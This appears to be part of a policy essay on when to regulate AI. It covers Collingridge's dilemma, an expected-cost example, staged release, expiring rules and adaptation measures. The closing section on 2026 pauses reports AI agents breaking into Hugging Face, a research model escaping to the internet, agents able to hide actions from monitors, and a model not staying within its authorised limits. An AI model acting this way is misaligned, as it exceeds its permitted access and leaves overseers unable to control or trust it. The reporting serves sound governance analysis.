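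Other writers expect less time to react. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI will continue to behave like past technologies. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, which may justify banning some products. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave even less time.

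The two sides disagree about several facts that researchers could investigate.

One question is whether AI can cause serious harm before it is widely adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before using a new tool, so slow diffusion offers little protection from misuse. To limit misuse, they rely on defenders benefiting from new tools at least as much as attackers do. They point out that defenders have made good use of programs that find software flaws faster than any person, which have been freely available for years. But schools, hospitals and power grids often lack the staff to do the same. It would be useful to compare how long hospitals take to repair a newly discovered flaw with how long attackers take to exploit it.

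When to act also depends on whether the danger begins before release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from deploying AI, so they treat the speed of research as less important. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this view, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation. But the damage was limited, and the incident doesn't show that larger dangers will arise the same way.

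They also disagree about how long a restriction can delay the spread of a dangerous model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a ban on releasing a dangerous model would delay its spread only briefly. A supporter of restrictions could reply that a few months are valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems. If the repairs take 18 months and the restriction delays the spread by six, defenders would need to start a year before the restriction begins.

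Evidence on diffusion since 2025 is mixed. AI has not caused widespread job losses, which fits the view that it spreads slowly, but the leading AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025. Neither fact settles how quickly a person with a new model could cause harm.

### A made-up decision

The value of waiting also depends on whether anyone is watching for the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI product has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. A restriction now would cost 5 units and prevent the harm completely. If the government waits and the harm occurs, repairing the damage would cost 60 units. Waiting therefore costs 0.1 × 60 = 6 units on average, so acting now is slightly better.

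Monitoring offers a third choice. It costs 1 unit and catches 80% of harmful cases early enough for a repair costing 20. The average cost is

1 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60) = 3.8.

This is better than acting now. If monitoring catches only 40% of harmful cases in time, the average rises to 5.4 and acting now is better again. The two options are equally good when monitoring catches half of them in time.

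| Chance of harm | Wait | Act now | Monitor and catch 80% | Monitor and catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 3 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 6 | 5 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 12 | 5 | 6.6 | 9.8 |

Good monitoring has the lowest expected loss of the available choices when the chance of harm is between about 3% and 14%. With poor monitoring, the range shrinks to about 6% to 9%. A government that isn't sure how well its monitoring works should therefore test it, for example by planting a few simulated incidents and counting how many its staff notice.

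Several changes to the example would reverse the answer:

- False alarms. If monitoring also raises the alarm in 10% of harmless cases, and the government pays for a repair each time, the average rises from 3.8 to 5.6. If it first orders an inspection costing 2 units, and the inspection always recognises a false alarm, false alarms add only about 0.2.
- A rule aimed at the wrong danger. If the early restriction prevents only half of the harm, acting now costs 5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 8, which is worse than waiting.
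- Irreversible harm. If the loss is 600 instead of 60, even monitoring that catches 80% of cases costs 14.6 on average. It would have to catch about 97% to be as good as acting now.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject using such calculations to set AI policy. They argue that forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. The table supports their objection, since raising the estimate from 1% to 20% changes the best choice from waiting to acting now. They add that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost to a restriction, and that people disagree about the value of freedom.

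The calculation is still useful for identifying which unknown matters most. If every plausible estimate of the chance of harm is above 20%, officials don't need to agree on the exact figure. If the estimates range from 5% to 15%, they would do better to improve monitoring or make repairs cheaper.

### Collingridge's remedy

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that people can later correct. He did not expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma. When two options look about equally good, a government should prefer the one whose mistakes will show up soon and cost little to fix. It should ask how anyone would discover a mistake, how much harm would occur before they responded, and what the correction would cost.

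A hospital introducing software that plans radiation treatment could sign a ten-year contract and stop making plans by hand, or it could sign for one year and have every planner make one plan a week without AI. The second choice costs more if the software works well. But if the software works badly, staff will notice when their own plans are better, and they will still know how to make plans by hand.

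Maintaining the old skill lowers the cost of a late repair. If that cost fell from 60 to 30 in the earlier calculation, waiting would cost 3 on average, slightly less than the 3.2 for even good monitoring. An organisation that can easily change course can therefore spend less on detecting every mistake early.

The remedy is hard to apply when the choice is irreversible. For example, a company can't publish a model's weights for a trial year and then withdraw them. A government can still start with a reversible choice by letting people use the model on the company's servers before it permits the company to publish the weights.

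### Staged release, review dates and expiring rules

A maker of voice-cloning software could release it in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It might start with 1,000 patients who have lost their speech, continue with film studios, then sell to the public, and publish the weights last, if at all. Before each stage, the company should state what result would make it call off the next one.

A small first stage can miss rare harms. If none of the 1,000 patients comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the usual 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of patients. At that rate, 30,000 of 10 million users would be harmed. Patients are also unlikely to use the software for fraud, so this stage provides almost no evidence about criminal use, however many patients take part.

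The European Union's AI Act provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which developers test a system under an authority's guidance before putting it on the market (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). The authority can suspend the test if serious problems arise, and companies that follow the agreed plan do not face fines. Companies learn how the rules apply to them, and officials see the system while it is still easy to change.

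A *review date* commits officials to reconsider a decision, but the decision stands if they are busy or cannot agree. An *expiring rule* ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. Suppose a regulator bans banks from accepting a voice as the only proof of identity. If the ban expires after two years, the regulator has to show that it is still useful in order to keep it. With only a review date, the ban continues unless the banks show that it is no longer useful.

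Whether to use an expiring permission or an expiring restriction depends on which mistake would be harder to correct. Permission to sell a product that might cause irreversible harm should expire, so that the seller has to produce new evidence. A restriction against a mild and easily repaired harm should also expire, because otherwise it may outlast its purpose. Officials can defeat either arrangement by renewing everything automatically, but that would be harder if the original rule listed the evidence a renewal requires.

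### Preparation that helps in several futures

Some measures are worth taking whether or not a particular forecast is right. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to others, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Governments mostly try to act on the first two steps, by controlling what companies build and release. *Adaptation* reduces the harm from a capability that is already available.

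Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secret information. The last column applies the same division to the made-up voice-cloning case.

| Type | Aim | Email attack | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or less attractive | Make staff contact details harder to find | Penalties for impersonation |
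| Defence | Stop the use from succeeding | Train staff, and let few people see secret files | Banks ask for a second proof of identity |
| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Keep some false documents on the company's servers | Freeze transfers and refund victims |

Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on development to become less effective as AI gets cheaper to build. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They also note that safeguards inside a model restrict useful as well as harmful work. For example, a model that refuses all questions about viruses is less useful to both terrorists and medical students. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and don't claim that the measures in their examples would work.

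Measures that would help however AI develops appeal to people who disagree about its future. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Extra security for hospitals would also protect them from ordinary criminals, even if AI attacks never became common.

Some resilience measures are riskier. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and the open release of models, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but that may be difficult with open releases, which can't be undone.

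Preparation also tends to be politically harder than restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a president can restrict a few companies with one order, while improving security in thousands of schools and hospitals takes money, laws and cooperation between agencies. Governments may therefore neglect preparation for years and then impose restrictions they could have avoided.

### Sorting risks by the response they need

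Governments cannot give every risk the same attention. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts risks by urgency and possible consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

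| | Local and easy to correct | Widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response: share reports, stop similar cases and help victims | Safeguards before deployment: test for dangerous abilities, and keep the means to take over or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management: check quality, listen to users and review periodically | Long-term monitoring: track different groups and adjust how people use AI |

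A wave of voice-cloning fraud would call for a rapid response because, although each theft is limited, criminals can copy the method quickly. Effects on employment and education call for long-term monitoring. The report cites a Bank of Korea finding that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. It notes that the study could not isolate AI's effect.

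Each response applies to a situation rather than a whole subject, so two kinds of fraud may belong in different cells. A risk can also move between cells, so the report recommends reassessing a product under routine management if it spreads widely, enters a high-impact setting such as a hospital, or causes a cluster of similar incidents.

The grid sets no numerical thresholds, so two regulators could sort the same risk differently. This matters most for slow and widespread harms. In the 1930s, asbestos would probably have been assigned to long-term monitoring, because most of the harm was slow to appear and there seemed to be plenty of time to intervene. Builders would have kept installing it while officials collected data. The report recommends "timely adjustment" for such cases, but a government using the grid should decide beforehand what finding would require it.

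The report also uses public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries are to respond. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country without such reporting would struggle to respond quickly, because officials might not learn that separate thefts used the same method.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 that show how warnings lead to action. In each case the developer made the decision itself.

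| Decision | What triggered it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Competition with other developers | METR reports in November that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled |
| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cyber risk | OpenAI restarts its largest planned run on 28 August |
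| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model gains limited internet access | Training resumes on 1 October |
| September: OpenAI shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model does not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | The decision leaves open what result would permit a release |

In August OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to better isolate its research systems, and that this work caused significant costs and delays. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed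 the pace of scaling". OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it collected evidence from smaller ones.

The break-in ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Under OpenAI's new rules, which aim for a much faster response, a monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

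This is a good rule because it settles in advance what happens when staff are unsure. Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one year had no such instruction. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, though the figure varies. Outsiders can't judge the rule until OpenAI also publishes how often the alarms sound and how often staff actually stop the work.

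eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules during the August pause. Updating them was reasonable after an incident that exposed gaps, provided the company also publishes Astra's results under the old rules.

Despite the August work, there was another escape on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training after 11 days. It said it had found no easy way for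 agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders cannot yet confirm that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

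Short pauses like these fit Collingridge's advice because they delay a company by days or weeks and are easy to reverse if the alarm was false. A wrong decision to resume is harder to correct, so an outside check would be most useful at that point. An evaluator could confirm the repairs before training restarts, as long as the company gives it access and the check can be finished quickly.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, before the public could use the model. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a commercially valuable release. OpenAI would need to publish the test, the original score and the score it now requires for others to judge a later release.

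In February, by contrast, Anthropic changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. The argument for this is serious, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave less careful ones to build the most powerful systems. But if every company adopted the same condition, two evenly matched companies could both continue, however worrying the evidence, because neither would have promised to stop.

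The change matters more if METR is right about Anthropic's faster progress, because the company then has less time to finish its safeguards before they are needed for the next model. Crossing Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research requires only better security and monitoring, so the company would not have to pause even if everyone agreed the threshold had been crossed.
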